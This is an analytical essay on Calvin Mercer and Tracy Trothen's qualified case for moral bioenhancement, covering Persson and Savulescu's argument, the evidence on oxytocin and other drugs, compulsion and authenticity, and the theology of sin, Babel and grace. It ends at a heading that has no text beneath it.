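# Calvin Mercer on moral bioenhancement and religious ideas of sin and virtue

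## The proposal to improve morality by biomedical means, and Mercer's writings on it

Moral bioenhancement is the attempt to improve people's moral motives, judgement or conduct by biomedical means such as drugs, brain stimulation or genetic change. Calvin Mercer, a professor of religion at East Carolina University, supports it with reservations in a book chapter written with Tracy Trothen, a scholar of religion at Queen's University in Ontario. They hold that safe and fairly distributed methods could help people become better if moral education and religious formation continue alongside them, but that the religious idea of sin is a reason for caution.

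Moral bioenhancement is part of a wider debate about human enhancement. Cognitive enhancement is the use of technology to raise mental abilities such as memory, attention or reasoning above their usual level. Transhumanism is the movement that favours using technology to extend human abilities far beyond their present limits. Two philosophical papers discussed moral enhancement in 2008. In one of them, *Moral Enhancement*, Thomas Douglas (2008) used the term to mean causing ourselves to have morally better motives. He offered it as a possible counter-example to blanket opposition to biomedical enhancement. Critics often complain that enhanced people would out-compete everyone else, but this complaint has much less force when people have only improved their motives.

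Ingmar Persson, of the University of Gothenburg, and Julian Savulescu, of Oxford, wrote the other paper and expanded it into the book *Unfit for the Future* in 2012. Mercer answers their argument. In *Cognitive Enhancement and Moral Bioenhancement*, Mercer and Trothen (2020) call the book the pivotal text in the field, but add that most scholars who responded to it thought the project too complex, too dangerous and unlikely to happen.

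### Persson and Savulescu's argument

Persson and Savulescu begin by claiming that people can do harm far more easily than they can do good on the same scale. Most city drivers could kill several people any day by steering into a crowd, but very few will ever get the chance to save as many. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011), they trace this to the way complex things hold together. Like a house of cards, a human life has countless supports, and removing any one of them brings it down, while keeping it up requires keeping nearly all of them in place.

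Their most persistent critic, the philosopher John Harris, found the claim absurd. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010), he argued that permanent measures such as smallpox vaccination surely save as many lives as the disease once took. Persson and Savulescu replied that eradicating smallpox took a ten-year programme covering every country, but someone who released a modified virus in the major airports could kill as many people much sooner.

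Science widens the gap. Since the invention of nuclear weapons, people have been able to cause what Persson and Savulescu call "ultimate harm", making worthwhile life on the planet permanently impossible. Biological weapons worry them more in one respect, because a single person could make one. In *The Duty to be Morally Enhanced*, Persson and Savulescu (2017) describe how Australian scientists accidentally produced a strain of mousepox that killed almost every infected mouse. The study went online, and mousepox is similar to human smallpox. A very large population will always include a few people who want to use such knowledge, and a few are enough to cause ultimate harm. Cognitive enhancement would add to this danger, because cleverer researchers would speed up science and so put the weapons within more people's reach.

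Harris took this as advice to put cognitive enhancement on hold until moral enhancement was ready. Persson and Savulescu denied it. They had said that scientific progress was for the worse in one respect, which leaves its overall value open, and they pointed out that finding a moral enhancer might require faster science. In a later paper they went further, speculating that technological development has been for the worse overall since about the mid-twentieth century, for as long as people cannot handle its most destructive products responsibly. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, argue that the proposal still gives a reason to oppose further cognitive enhancement while moral enhancement is far off, and that acting on this reason would threaten the development of moral enhancement too.

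For most of their history, human beings lived in groups of perhaps 150 people, with tools that affected only their immediate surroundings. In *Unfit for the future*, a short version of the book's argument, Savulescu and Persson (2012) hold that evolution fitted human moral feeling to that life. People care most about kin and friends and about the near future, and they feel much more responsible for what they individually cause than for what they allow or do as one of many. All of these limits make climate change hard to address, because billions of people each add an imperceptible amount of carbon dioxide, and those who suffer most will be strangers, many of them not yet born. Voters with such attitudes are unlikely to elect a government that asks them to make sacrifices.

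Moral education could in principle correct this, but Persson and Savulescu think it too slow. Scientific knowledge accumulates because each generation can pass it to the next, but moral competence, like artistic skill, is largely lost when the person who acquired it dies, so every generation has to train itself again. In *Moral Enhancement as a Possible Way Out*, Persson and Savulescu (2012) compare some 2,500 years of moral teaching since the first great moralists with the technical progress of the same period, and find the moral gains modest.

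Persson and Savulescu's case for a biomedical supplement depends on the claim that altruism and a sense of justice have a partly biological basis. They cite capuchin monkeys, which often refuse a piece of cucumber when a partner gets a grape for the same task. They also cite a study by Björn Wallace and colleagues in which twins played the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Identical twins resembled each other strikingly in what they offered and what they would accept, while fraternal twins did not. Persson and Savulescu also point to the greater average empathy of women, which is weaker evidence because upbringing also differs between the sexes. Even the twin results show only that genes influence behavior in a game about money, not that anyone can find a drug that strengthens fairness without disturbing something else.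 Persson and Savulescu themselves say that no sufficiently precise means exists and that perhaps none ever will.

They therefore call for research. They describe their proposal as "cautious" because, although they think the need is great enough to explore every possible means, they would apply biomedical ones only if these prove safe and effective. They define moral enhancement narrowly as strengthening a person's disposition to try to do what is right for its own sake. A drug that made someone a stronger swimmer would help with rescues but would not qualify. In a wider sense, they would also count treatments that weaken the motives competing with altruism and justice, and they use the religious list of seven deadly sins to identify these motives. They think greed, lust, envy and the rest have plausible evolutionary explanations and that biomedical means might suitably modify them.

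### Compulsion, freedom and moral education

The two dangers behind the argument call for enhancement on different scales. Passing a climate policy in a democracy would require changing a majority of voters, while stopping a lone bioterrorist would require treating almost everyone, including the people least inclined to accept treatment. The second danger is thus a reason to make enhancement compulsory, and Persson and Savulescu drew that conclusion in 2008. In a passage quoted by the review *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* (2014), they wrote that safe moral enhancement should probably be obligatory, like education or fluoride in the water.

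Later they wrote more guardedly. In the 2012 book they said that some children should undergo moral bioenhancement, on the grounds that children do not consent to ordinary moral education either and that early influence works best. By 2017 their wording was that they "do not rule out" imposing it without informed consent, and that some instances could be justified in the way that coercive laws are. This is a softer statement than the one of 2008, but they have not withdrawn the original view. (Mercer and Trothen treat compulsion as an open question.)

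They had no need to revise their view of education. In 2008 they already presented biomedical means as a complement to social and educational ones, and in 2012 they said that traditional moral education might have the largest part to play and that schools should do more of it. Their reason was that the hormone oxytocin seems to increase sympathy mainly within a person's own group, so anyone who used it would also need arguments against treating race or sex as morally relevant. People also have to work out what justice consists in by reasoning, and no drug can do that for them.

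Harris's main objection, which drew on Milton's *Paradise Lost*, was that the ability to stand is worth nothing without the freedom to fall, so people whom a treatment had made incapable of wrongdoing would deserve no credit for acting well. Persson and Savulescu answered with a dilemma. If people are free even though causes fully determine their choices, then enhanced people would act as naturally virtuous people do now, and nobody thinks the virtuous are less free than others. If freedom instead requires choices without sufficient causes, then no treatment that acts on causes could be fully effective, and people would remain free.

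This seems right for a treatment that strengthens a motive while leaving it responsive to reasons, but it would not cover a device that removed the option of doing wrong. Persson and Savulescu have also imagined such a device, the "God Machine", a computer that monitors every mind and alters a person's decision just before a murder, torture or rape. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, Persson and Savulescu (2016) concede that it would take away both the freedom and the ability to commit these acts, and they do not present it as a true case of moral bioenhancement. They still defend it, and ask why people who are comfortable with an all-knowing God who permits atrocities should object to a machine that prevents them.

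### Whether flawed people can make the remedy

If human beings are as morally deficient as Persson and Savulescu say, the people who design, choose and administer the treatment will be deficient too. This is the central objection in *Moral Enhancement Won't Work For The Very Reason It Is Claimed To* (2014), by Andersson, then a master's student at Gothenburg. A writer in Public Discourse likewise asks how such people could be trusted to choose enhancement over debasement. The philosopher Robert Sparrow made a political version of the objection in *Better living through chemistry* (2013). He argued that any technology for shaping people's dispositions is much more likely to serve bad ends than good ones, partly because it gives those who do the enhancing power over those who receive it.

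Persson and Savulescu had raised this difficulty themselves in 2012, calling it the "bootstrapping problem". People in need of moral improvement must first care enough about it to fund the research, and must then use the results wisely. Persson and Savulescu thought the first requirement manageable because the research need not cost much, but admitted that humanity's record with other technologies gives little encouragement about the second. They replied mainly by comparing risks. Nobody can guarantee against misuse, but doing nothing leaves people as they are, with weapons that could end civilisation. They added that the practice should become safer over time, as experience grows and the people in charge of it become morally better.

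The comparison gives a reason to do research, since doing research doesn't commit anyone to using the results. The hope of gradual improvement is less well founded, because it assumes that the first rounds go roughly right and that people with defective moral judgement would notice if they hadn't. If a treatment made its recipients more loyal to their own group, that group might well consider it a success.

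This is a version of an old religious problem, because the Christian doctrine of sin also holds that the people who try to mend the fault share it. Mercer and Trothen similarly remark in passing that these enhancements are very unlikely to be perfect, because human beings are creating them.

### Mercer's career and his texts on the subject

Mercer came to the subject of enhancement late, after working in two other disciplines. According to his International Society for Science and Religion profile, *Dr. Calvin Mercer*, he trained in biblical criticism and hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation, and published in that field for many years. He also trained in clinical psychology, practised part-time for over a decade, and drew on that work for *Slaves to Faith*, a book about the fundamentalist mind.

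Mercer was the founding chair of the unit on human enhancement and transhumanism in the American Academy of Religion, the main scholarly association for the study of religion in the United States. He and the sociologist Steve Fuller co-edit the book series Palgrave Studies in the Future of Humanity and Its Successors, which has fifteen volumes so far. He also sits on the academic advisory council of the Christian Transhumanist Association. His posts place him among enhancement's sympathisers, though the book series includes a wide range of views.

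Little of Mercer's writing deals directly with moral bioenhancement. His only long treatment of it is the chapter he wrote with Trothen, which appeared online in November 2020 and is chapter 6 of their 2021 book *Religion and the Technological Future*. They wrote it as an introduction for students, with discussion questions at the end. At one point they say they aim to describe the issues the religions will face, not to settle them. In many sentences they therefore report what a religious community might conclude, and a reader has to distinguish these from statements of their own views.

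Mercer's other texts touch the subject at the edges:

- In 2017 he and Trothen edited *Religion and Human Enhancement*, a collection with a whole part on moral bioenhancement, including chapters by critics. Savulescu supplied an endorsement. The editors chose contributors who disagree, so the contents are poor evidence of what either editor thinks.
- The notes to a podcast interview from the same year, the Christian Transhumanist Association's *Theology & the Trickiest Questions in Transhumanism* (2017), list five categories of enhancement. Only "Moral enhancement?" has a question mark, which may be the host's.
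- Mercer (2020), in *A Theological Embrace of Transhuman and Posthuman Beings*, asks whether radically enhanced or artificial beings could receive salvation. He names the moral domain once, among those that technology will transform, and refers readers to other authors in a note. The article matters here for a different idea, that technology can be a means of grace.
- Mercer (2024), in *Neither God Nor Human*, turned to artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, which he calls the "Machine-Other".
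- His most recent statement is a contribution to a debate that the Lutheran theologian Ted Peters hosts. There, in *Debating AI, Post-Humanity, and Calvin Mercer* (2026), Mercer supports using AI to enhance humanity and even to generate a posthuman species, with qualifications, and calls his approach more "proactionary" than that of some colleagues, meaning readier to accept some risk for the sake of likely benefits. He does not discuss making people more moral by biomedical means.

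The evidence that Mercer has a view on moral bioenhancement comes almost entirely from a chapter he wrote with Trothen. They call themselves "your authors" throughout and do not say who drafted what. Trothen was the one who had already written on the topic. Her chapter in the 2017 collection, "Moral Bioenhancement from the Margins: An Intersectional Christian Theological Reconsideration", is one of the two works to which Mercer's 2020 note refers the reader. The joint chapter's claims that virtues depend on social position, and that a woman who already sacrifices too much does not need more altruism, are close to the approach named in that title. Trothen therefore seems more likely than Mercer to have written those pages, though this is a guess.

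Other ideas in the chapter also appear in work Mercer wrote alone. The chapter draws a warning from the Tower of Babel, the Genesis story of people who try to build up to heaven, and his 2026 statement repeats it as a warning against human pride. His 2020 article had already used the neighbouring stories of Cain and the flood to argue that powerful technology can do serious damage in the hands of people without humility. It is fair to attribute the ideas he repeats in his own texts to him personally, and the rest of the chapter to Mercer and Trothen jointly.

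## Mercer and Trothen's conditional case for moral bioenhancement

Mercer and Trothen conclude that moral bioenhancements "could be hugely valuable in today's world", but they want the methods to be safe, fair and affordable, and accompanied by continued moral education and knowledge of how social systems favour some groups over others. They doubt that a pill alone would be enough, because a person is more than a set of parts to repair. They also think it would be wrong to give up on the project just because it is difficult, since people would then do less good than they reasonably could. People already know how to address climate change, for example, but they argue that the will to do so is lacking, and that moral bioenhancement might help supply it where higher intelligence would not.

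Trothen (2017) was less favourable when she wrote alone. In *Moral Bioenhancement through An Intersectional Theo-Ethical Lens*, she judged that moral bioenhancements were "for now" unwarranted, with possible exceptions, and expected more from better education and perhaps from spiritual practices. The two conclusions are compatible, because someone can oppose using today's drugs and still want research on better ones. In 2017 she also allowed that safe enhancements could become very desirable under much the same conditions as in the joint chapter, but the chapter puts more weight on the possible benefits. That may be Mercer's influence, since he is generally willing to accept some risk, but the chapter alone isn't enough to tell.

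### Drugs and brain stimulation

Mercer and Trothen name four substances and several kinds of brain stimulation as candidates:

- Methylphenidate (sold as Ritalin), a stimulant that doctors prescribe for attention disorders, reduces impulsive aggression. It can also help people think more carefully, including about ethical questions.
- Modafinil (Provigil), which keeps people awake, may increase empathy, cooperation and trust.
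- Serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain, increases empathy and makes people more averse to harming others.
- Oxytocin, a hormone involved in social bonding, increases trust, cooperation and empathy, but it increases altruism only towards people whom the user sees as close.
- Transcranial direct current stimulation, which passes a weak current through the scalp, may increase cooperation and make good social behaviour easier to learn. This and other kinds of stimulation can cause headaches or seizures and may change a person's personality.

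They took most of this from Trothen's 2017 article, often in the same words, so the claims were already some years old when the book came out. Neither the article nor the joint chapter cites a study for the effects of methylphenidate, modafinil or serotonin, and the chapter's source for the effect of electrical stimulation on cooperation is a magazine article. Mercer and Trothen are also inconsistent about methylphenidate. They say that Ritalin reduces aggression, then list methylphenidate among the stimulants that heighten it, an effect they think could be useful in competitive sport. Both effects might occur in different people or at different doses, but they do not mention that this is the same drug. Serotonin does not pass from the blood into the brain, so an enhancement programme would have to use some other drug that acts on the brain's own supply.

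Researchers have studied oxytocin much more closely. In 2005 a team led by the economist Ernst Fehr reported that a nasal spray of the hormone made people more willing to entrust money to a stranger. Later attempts to repeat the result produced conflicting findings. *Oxytocin and Trust*, by researchers who had run one of these replications, concludes that oxytocin does not increase trust in all people and situations, but reports a hint of an effect in men who were distrustful to begin with. The University of Zurich's *Oxytocin Selectively Boosts Trust* (2026) describes how Fehr and three colleagues then tested for this effect in 359 such men. Those who received oxytocin entrusted about 15% more money to a stranger than those who received a placebo. When the researchers added data from an earlier study, for a total of 578 men, the increase was almost 17%. They had fixed their hypothesis in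 advance, which makes this stronger evidence than most work on the hormone, but they did not test women. Mercer and Trothen's unqualified claim that oxytocin increases trust is therefore wrong, though it seems to hold for distrustful men.

Results on altruism vary even more from person to person. In *Early life adversity shapes neural and behavioural responses to oxytocin*, Marsh, Jeske and colleagues (2026) gave 54 healthy men either oxytocin or a placebo in a double-blind trial. Each man had 60 euros and could give up to one euro to each of a series of strangers, most of whom the researchers described as in need. Oxytocin had no significant effect on giving overall. But among men who reported more childhood neglect or abuse than the median participant, donations averaged 8.22 euros on the placebo and 15.68 on oxytocin. Among the rest, they averaged 20.01 euros on the placebo and 9.46 on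 oxytocin. The four groups had between 10 and 17 members each, so the exact figures may not hold up, but a drug that halves how much some users give would be a poor moral enhancer for them.

The effect also depends on how a choice is framed. People will often give up more money to spare a stranger a painful electric shock than to spare themselves one. Zhang, Ni and Li (2025), in *Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference*, found that this extra concern disappeared when the choice was about avoiding a loss of money rather than gaining it. In a second, placebo-controlled experiment, oxytocin restored the extra concern for losses but made no difference for gains.

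In all three experiments oxytocin made at least some people treat strangers better, so Mercer and Trothen go too far when they say that it increases altruism only towards those close to the user. But a stranger may not belong to a rival group, and some evidence supports their worry about favouritism where groups compete. This evidence goes back to experiments on men such as those in *Oxytocin promotes human ethnocentrism* (2011). More recently, researchers measured the hormone in the urine of Tsimane' football players in the Bolivian Amazon before and after matches. According to the University of Zurich's *Oxytocin Linked to Group Competition* (2026), men's levels rose most after games against familiar rivals and also rose strongly after games against people who were not Tsimane'. The researchers could not tell whether these rises had more to do with loyalty to the team or hostility to the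 opponents.

Other experiments suggest the opposite. In *Intranasal oxytocin interacts with testosterone reactivity to modulate parochial altruism*, Cherki, Winter and colleagues (2024) call the findings on relations between groups inconsistent and cite several studies in which oxytocin made people kinder to outsiders or less aggressive towards them. In their own experiment, 204 students played a game in which pairs competed for money. Men whose testosterone rose were more willing to sacrifice for their own pair, and oxytocin greatly weakened this tendency.

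People also favour their own group without taking oxytocin. In *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries* (2025), the odds that participants would make a generous choice were about 4.6 times as high when the other person belonged to their own group. More generous participants discriminated more between the groups. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a drug could make people kinder overall but less even-handed.

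Mercer and Trothen's remedy, borrowed from Persson and Savulescu, is to pair oxytocin with reasoning against prejudice. The review *Loneliness and social conformity* (2025) describes an experiment that gives this idea some support, in which people with strongly xenophobic attitudes gave more to refugees when they received oxytocin and also learned that their peers were generous. But the review also mentions a result in which oxytocin increased immediate compliance with social norms while reducing internalisation. If that is right, people may behave better while the drug and the social pressure last without acquiring the conviction that moral education is supposed to produce. Later in the chapter, Mercer and Trothen themselves say it is unclear whether even education about social justice would make oxytocin more helpful than harmful, since thinking in terms of "us" and "them" has deep emotional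 roots.

The average effects are small as well. Niazi (2026), in *Therapeutic modulation of empathy*, cites a pooled analysis of more than 1,100 people in which oxytocin raised empathy by 0.24 standard deviations, and by less after a correction for unpublished studies. He gives about 0.2 for magnetic brain stimulation, with little sign that the change lasts. Mindfulness programmes of more than 24 hours did better, at 0.37. Non-medical methods do not always work either. *Brief empathy interventions online can decrease but not increase empathic tendencies* (2025) reports that short exercises could lower empathy but not raise it. Mercer and Trothen had in mind role-play and simulation, which demand more than a short online exercise. The evidence so far favours their emphasis on sustained training over their statement that drugs are currently the most promising route.

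### Altruism, aggression and context

Even if a drug reliably made people more altruistic, Mercer and Trothen would object to giving it to everyone, because they think what counts as moral improvement depends on a person's situation. A woman who already sacrifices too much for others could neglect herself even more. People should also sometimes use force or confront others, as when they push a pedestrian out of the path of a car or challenge a bully. Some people may need to become more prudent first, and some of them may not need any other change.

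The argument comes from Trothen's 2017 article, where she wrote that she was convinced context is the main reason morality is so hard to define. Mercer adopted this view in their joint chapter, where the two write that "your authors believe" it. Trothen developed the argument most fully for pride. Theologians have often treated pride as the basic sin, and the powerful people who develop enhancement technologies may well have too much of it. But marginalized people more often lack confidence and self-love, and for them more pride could be a virtue that helps them resist. She makes the same point about empathy, citing psychological studies in which wealthier people showed less of it, and about self-sacrifice. She says churches have too often urged meekness on people in abusive relationships who needed to be more assertive.

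The examples of the car and the bully are weaker than the others. A person who shoves a pedestrian to safety acts from concern for the pedestrian, and a drug that strengthened this concern would make the shove more likely. Such cases are a reason not to confuse morality with gentleness, but Persson and Savulescu want to strengthen the motive to do what is right, and acting on that motive can require force. The cases of excessive self-sacrifice are harder for them to answer because the motive is already too strong. They could reply that their proposal includes a sense of justice, which would cover fairness to oneself. But it is unclear whether any drug could strengthen altruism and justice in the right proportion.

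James Hughes, a Buddhist transhumanist, has suggested that doctors might one day get round this problem by drawing up a biochemical profile of each person and choosing which virtues to enhance accordingly. Mercer and Trothen take this seriously, and infer that religions may have to judge an enhancement person by person. But doctors would also need to know about the patient's life, because a profile of her brain chemistry would not reveal a violent husband or an exploitative employer, the facts that matter in Trothen's examples.

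Mercer and Trothen apply the argument to an elderly person with dementia who behaves violently. They point out that a moral enhancement pill that reduces aggression in other violent people might not work when dementia causes the aggression. They also ask whether the patient is the right person to treat, since it might be more therapeutic to increase the empathy and compassion of some of the care home's staff and managers. They conclude that people with different perspectives, including those most affected, should help decide who needs to become better and how, which they call "co-design".

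The example, which also first appeared in Trothen's article, is useful because it gives us reason to question the habit of treating the least powerful person in the room as the problem. A more attentive nurse might notice that the patient is frightened or in pain. But the proposed solution fits badly with the argument about self-sacrifice. Most care workers are women in a demanding job, and many may already give more than is good for them, so managers are better candidates for the drug. An employer who offered it would also pressure staff to take it, and it would do nothing about a home with too few staff on duty.

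### Choice and compulsion

If moral enhancement were voluntary, the people who chose it would probably be those who needed it least. Mercer and Trothen call this a conundrum. Trothen had explained that people without empathy or compassion may not want to acquire them unless doing so serves some other interest, while those who volunteer may already be too devoted to others. The problem is greatest for faults that people seldom mind having, such as callousness. It is smaller for a violent temper, which many people regret and would be glad to lose.

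Compulsion would solve this, and Mercer and Trothen mention that enhancements could be added to tap water, as fluoride is. They see a utilitarian argument for compulsory use once a method is proven, since the good of the many might outweigh anyone's wish to opt out. In *Radical Human Enhancement and Ethics* (2020), an earlier chapter of the same book, they add that refusing a moral enhancement affects other people, just as taking one does. But they also say that compulsion would take away people's ability to consent to potentially becoming a different person, and that many would resist. They leave the choice between these arguments to their readers.

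Their argument from context would justify a firmer answer. Adding a drug to the water gives everyone the same treatment, including people whom more altruism would harm. In the experiment by Marsh and colleagues, for example, the same dose of oxytocin was associated with higher donations in one group of men and lower donations in the other. Compulsion would be easier to defend if officials could fit the treatment to each person, but they would then have to decide what is wrong with each citizen's character. Trothen's concern about who gets to define virtue applies especially to a government with that power.

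### Freedom and authenticity

John Harris objects that virtue requires the freedom to do wrong. Mercer and Trothen describe the dispute over this objection as one about authenticity, meaning that a person's choices reflect his or her values and integrity. As Trothen explains, Harris favours improving people's ability to reason about moral questions but opposes changing their dispositions directly, because he thinks examining one's own choices is essential to autonomy.

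Hughes takes the other side, arguing that some people have neurological obstacles that prevent them from acting on the values they hold, and that a drug that removed such an obstacle would make them more themselves. On this view, the drug would be a kind of therapy for a man who believes in patience but flies into rages. Mercer and Trothen find this plausible but ask who decides what a person's authentic self is. Trothen was more uneasy in 2017, because people tend to use the social norms of the day to judge which traits are defects.

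They illustrate the difficulty with a person who, after moral enhancement, refuses life-extending treatment unless everyone in the world can have it. The refusal may be admirable, but it is hard to say whether it comes from the person or from the drug. They also observe that unenhanced choices are less free than people suppose, since advertisers constantly tell consumers what to want. This observation helps Hughes less than it may seem to, since Trothen had already pointed out that existing limits on freedom do not justify adding more.

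Harris and Hughes disagree less than the chapter suggests, because they have different cases in mind. Hughes's argument is strongest for someone who wanted the change beforehand and could stop the treatment, while Harris's is strongest against something like the God Machine or a treatment that changes people's values without their consent. Trothen thought most methods under development would strengthen a disposition but still let people make moral mistakes and learn from them. She made a possible exception for electrical brain stimulation, which might change thought patterns unpredictably. Mercer and Trothen share this concern and quote a neurologist who reports that magnetic pulses can alter how threatening a face appears.

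### The criterion for an acceptable enhancement

Mercer and Trothen propose "religious integrity" as the standard for religions to use in judging enhancements. Under this standard, an enhancement becomes unacceptable when its design or use violates a religion's beliefs. Many ethicists instead accept treatments that restore normal functioning and object to those that go beyond it. Mercer and Trothen reject normality as the dividing line for religions because ideas of what is normal change and often reflect the position of whoever holds them.

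This test shows believers where to look for an answer but doesn't give them one, which may be why the book has been criticized for offering them no criteria. A Buddhist and a Christian could apply the test and reach opposite conclusions, and so could two Christians who disagree about whether drugs tamper with God's creation.

The chapter also contains a more definite version, which Mercer and Trothen credit only to "one of your authors". The wording matches Trothen's article, so it is hers. It starts from the biblical teaching that people are made in the image of God, which Trothen understands more in terms of relationships than of reason or self-determination. An enhancement goes too far when it makes people stop valuing the interdependence of life and refuse their responsibility to use their creativity for the good of relationships, and particularly for people at the margins of society.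 By this test, a drug could be acceptable even if it took someone far beyond the normal range, but not if it strengthened its users' attachment to their own nation and made them indifferent to refugees.

Taken literally, the test is lenient, because a drug could make someone care much less about others without making them stop caring altogether. Mercer and Trothen set a stricter standard for cognitive enhancement, saying that religions may find an enhancement inadequate if it makes the user cleverer but not more caring. They clearly have the same standard in mind for moral enhancement. The stricter standard is more useful, but it depends on a drug's effects on character, so nobody can apply it until people have taken the drug for some time.

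### Precaution and proaction

Someone therefore has to decide whether to go ahead before the effects are known. Mercer and Trothen distinguish a precautionary approach, which holds a technology back while its dangers are unknown or suspected, from the opposite, "proactionary" approach, which accepts some risk. They trace the second term to the transhumanist Max More. They quote Harris's remark that "therapy delayed is therapy denied", and compare the choice to the one over COVID-19 vaccines in 2020, when some people would have taken a vaccine before the usual trials were complete and others preferred to wait. They also report the argument that if responsible countries ban an enhancement, less responsible ones will develop it anyway.

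For moral bioenhancement, Mercer and Trothen recommend an "appropriate balance" between the two. People should take reasonable risks to do good, and the vulnerable should not bear the brunt of those risks. This guidance settles some easy cases, which most people would decide the same way without it. It would allow researchers to test oxytocin on informed adult volunteers, and it would rule out trying a new drug first on nursing-home residents who cannot consent.

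Suppose instead that a distrustful man asks his doctor for the spray that Fehr and his colleagues tested. The likely benefit is modest, and the long-term effects are uncertain. The advice to balance precaution and proaction doesn't specify how much weight the doctor should give each. Mercer and Trothen's argument from context is more helpful because it would lead the doctor to ask why the man is distrustful. If other people have repeatedly cheated him, his distrust may be protecting him, and the spray could expose him to more cheating.

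The balance is hardest to apply to Persson and Savulescu's fear of ultimate harm. If they are right, waiting is also a risk, so a cautious person could favour either course. The comparison with vaccines does not help here, because a vaccine trial can count infections among vaccinated and unvaccinated people, but no trial of a moral enhancer could measure how much it reduced the chance that someone would release a deadly virus.

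## Sin, grace and the formation of character in Mercer's account

Mercer and Trothen's religious reason for caution is sin, a word they use in two ways. In *Transhumanism, the Posthuman, and the Religions*, another chapter of their book, Mercer and Trothen (2020) describe the monotheistic view that sin estranges people from God and that reconciliation comes through means such as grace, confession and atonement. In the chapter on moral bioenhancement, they mean only that people tend towards self-serving and even hateful behaviour, which an atheist could accept. The difference matters because a drug might change how people behave without changing their relationship with God.

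### Sin and the Tower of Babel

In Genesis 11, people set out to build a tower "with its top in the heavens". God says that nothing they propose will now be impossible for them, then confuses their language and scatters them over the earth. Mercer and Trothen acknowledge that the story has several interpretations and choose one in which the builders are trying to be God. On this reading, people are right to fulfil the potential God gave them, but as creatures they should not try to know everything. The story may therefore be a warning against seeking complete knowledge through cognitive enhancement or "divine moral perfection with pharmaceutics".

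The warning applies better to the pursuit of knowledge than to the pursuit of goodness. Judaism and Christianity do not usually treat the wish to resemble God in goodness as a sin. Leviticus tells the Israelites to be holy because God is holy, and Jesus tells his followers to be perfect as their heavenly Father is perfect. Mercer and Trothen also describe theosis, the Eastern Orthodox teaching that salvation raises a person into the life of God through purification and illumination. If the builders' fault has a moral equivalent, it must be pursuing perfection out of pride and without God's help. But hardly anyone in the debate over moral bioenhancement aims at perfection. Persson and Savulescu, for example, would accept making people good enough that they do not destroy themselves.

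The reading is more convincing where it concerns power. Mercer and Trothen think the story is directed particularly at those with the most social and economic power, who can impose their plans on everyone else. For moral bioenhancement, these would be the companies and governments that decided which traits to strengthen, and they could do a lot of harm even if they were not aiming at perfection.

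After discussing Babel, the two authors turn to sin in general. They argue that because people tend to be selfish, society should not rush uncritically into every new technology, but they do not treat sin as a reason to stop. They add that religions also have a duty to do good, and that enhancement might help believers do more of it. Mercer (2017) had already reasoned this way on his own in *Resurrection of the Body and Cryonics*, an article about preserving the dead at very low temperatures in the hope of reviving them. He wrote that God can work through radical technologies, but that people with selfish motives can use them to build "enormous Towers of Babel".

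This is sensible but general, since it applies as much to gene editing and armed drones as to a drug for empathy. Moral bioenhancement is unusual because it is meant to reduce the selfishness that makes other technologies dangerous. But the people who offer it may be selfish too, so how much caution is needed depends on who wants the treatment and why. A company that gives its staff a drug to make them more cooperative has an obvious interest in making them docile, while a man who asks his doctor for something to stop him shouting at his children probably has no comparable motive.

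Later in the chapter, Mercer and Trothen discuss whether enhanced people would still choose freely. They imagine that people might stop making bad choices altogether, and write that in "a heavenly scenario" moral bioenhancement might end sin. They immediately add "Or not", because human beings are very unlikely to make a perfect remedy.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a drug could abolish sin, but it doesn't show that a drug couldn't reduce it. Fallible people make vaccines that prevent a great deal of disease, though not all of it. A treatment that led violent men to commit half as many assaults would be well worth having, even though plenty of sin would remain. An argument against improvement would have to show that flawed makers tend to produce treatments that leave people worse. Mercer and Trothen come closest to this when they discuss artificial intelligence. They point out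 that the programmers at leading companies are overwhelmingly not people of colour, and worry that racial attitudes will enter the software, which will then amplify them. A moral enhancer could have a similar bias if its designers mistook their own manners for virtue. But this is a reason to involve other people in the design, as Mercer and Trothen recommend, and they still hope for improvement.

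There is also a better religious reason to doubt that a drug could end sin. On the monotheistic definition of sin, someone could treat everybody kindly and remain estranged from God. And in Genesis, as Mercer and Trothen tell it, God made human beings "very good", including their moral abilities, and the first couple then freely made irresponsible decisions. If people with very good moral abilities could go wrong, even a flawless drug that gave everyone such abilities would not guarantee good conduct. Mercer and Trothen do not draw this conclusion, but it follows from their reading.

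### Grace and the created co-creator

Mercer's hopes for technology draw on the theologian Philip Hefner's description of human beings as "created co-creators". Creativity is one of God's qualities, so people who bear God's image are meant to create too. Mercer and Trothen explain that people must create humbly, knowing that they make mistakes and sin. They must also intend to do good and keep trying, as a community, to discern what God wants.

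In his 2020 article on transhuman and posthuman beings, Mercer concludes that God works through people to develop technologies for good, and so "technology can be a means of grace". Grace is God's unearned favour and help, and Christians traditionally use the phrase for baptism, communion, preaching and prayer. Mercer extends the phrase to the good that people do with their practical skills. In the book, he and Trothen compare technology to a doctor's hands, through which God can also work.

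The claim concerns only what technology can be, so it does not show that any particular drug qualifies. If a clinic and its patients together developed a drug to help people control their tempers, it might meet Hefner's conditions. If a prison secretly gave the same drug to inmates to keep them quiet, that use would fail the test of communal discernment, and probably the test of good intentions, even if it reduced violence just as much. Mercer and Trothen admit that the approach is optimistic about technology and that other Christians have started from different assumptions. Some, influenced by Greek philosophy, have regarded the physical world as evil and would not expect God to act through machines.

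Mercer's other argument about grace concerns salvation. He recalls a dispute in the first-century church over whether Gentiles (non-Jews) who followed Jesus had to be circumcised and keep other parts of the Jewish law. Paul's opponents said they did, but Paul argued in his letter to the Galatians that justification, being put right with God, comes by grace through faith. As Mercer describes it, God's covenant with Abraham required an altered body, while Paul held that the new covenant does not and that justification requires only that a person accept God's grace.

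Mercer argues that Christianity could accept radically enhanced or artificial beings, as the church once accepted Gentiles even though many of its members wanted to keep them out. He concedes that a robot is very different from a Gentile, and that theologians would still need to ask whether such beings have free will and whether they are fallen.

Mercer does not apply the argument to moral bioenhancement, but his premises seem to have consequences for it. If justification requires no change to the body, then no church could make a moral enhancer a condition of salvation, and believers who declined it would have the same standing before God as those who took it. No one could earn God's favour by taking it, any more than by giving to charity. The enhancer could still have a place in sanctification, the growth in holiness that follows justification. If technology can be a means of grace, then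 a treatment that made a believer more patient could be one way God helps her to grow.

The separation may be less clear in practice. A person has to accept grace, and acceptance may depend on trust and humility, which a drug might affect. Paul's argument, as Mercer reads it, rules out requiring a change to the body but leaves open whether such a change could make faith easier for someone.

### Whether technology is neutral

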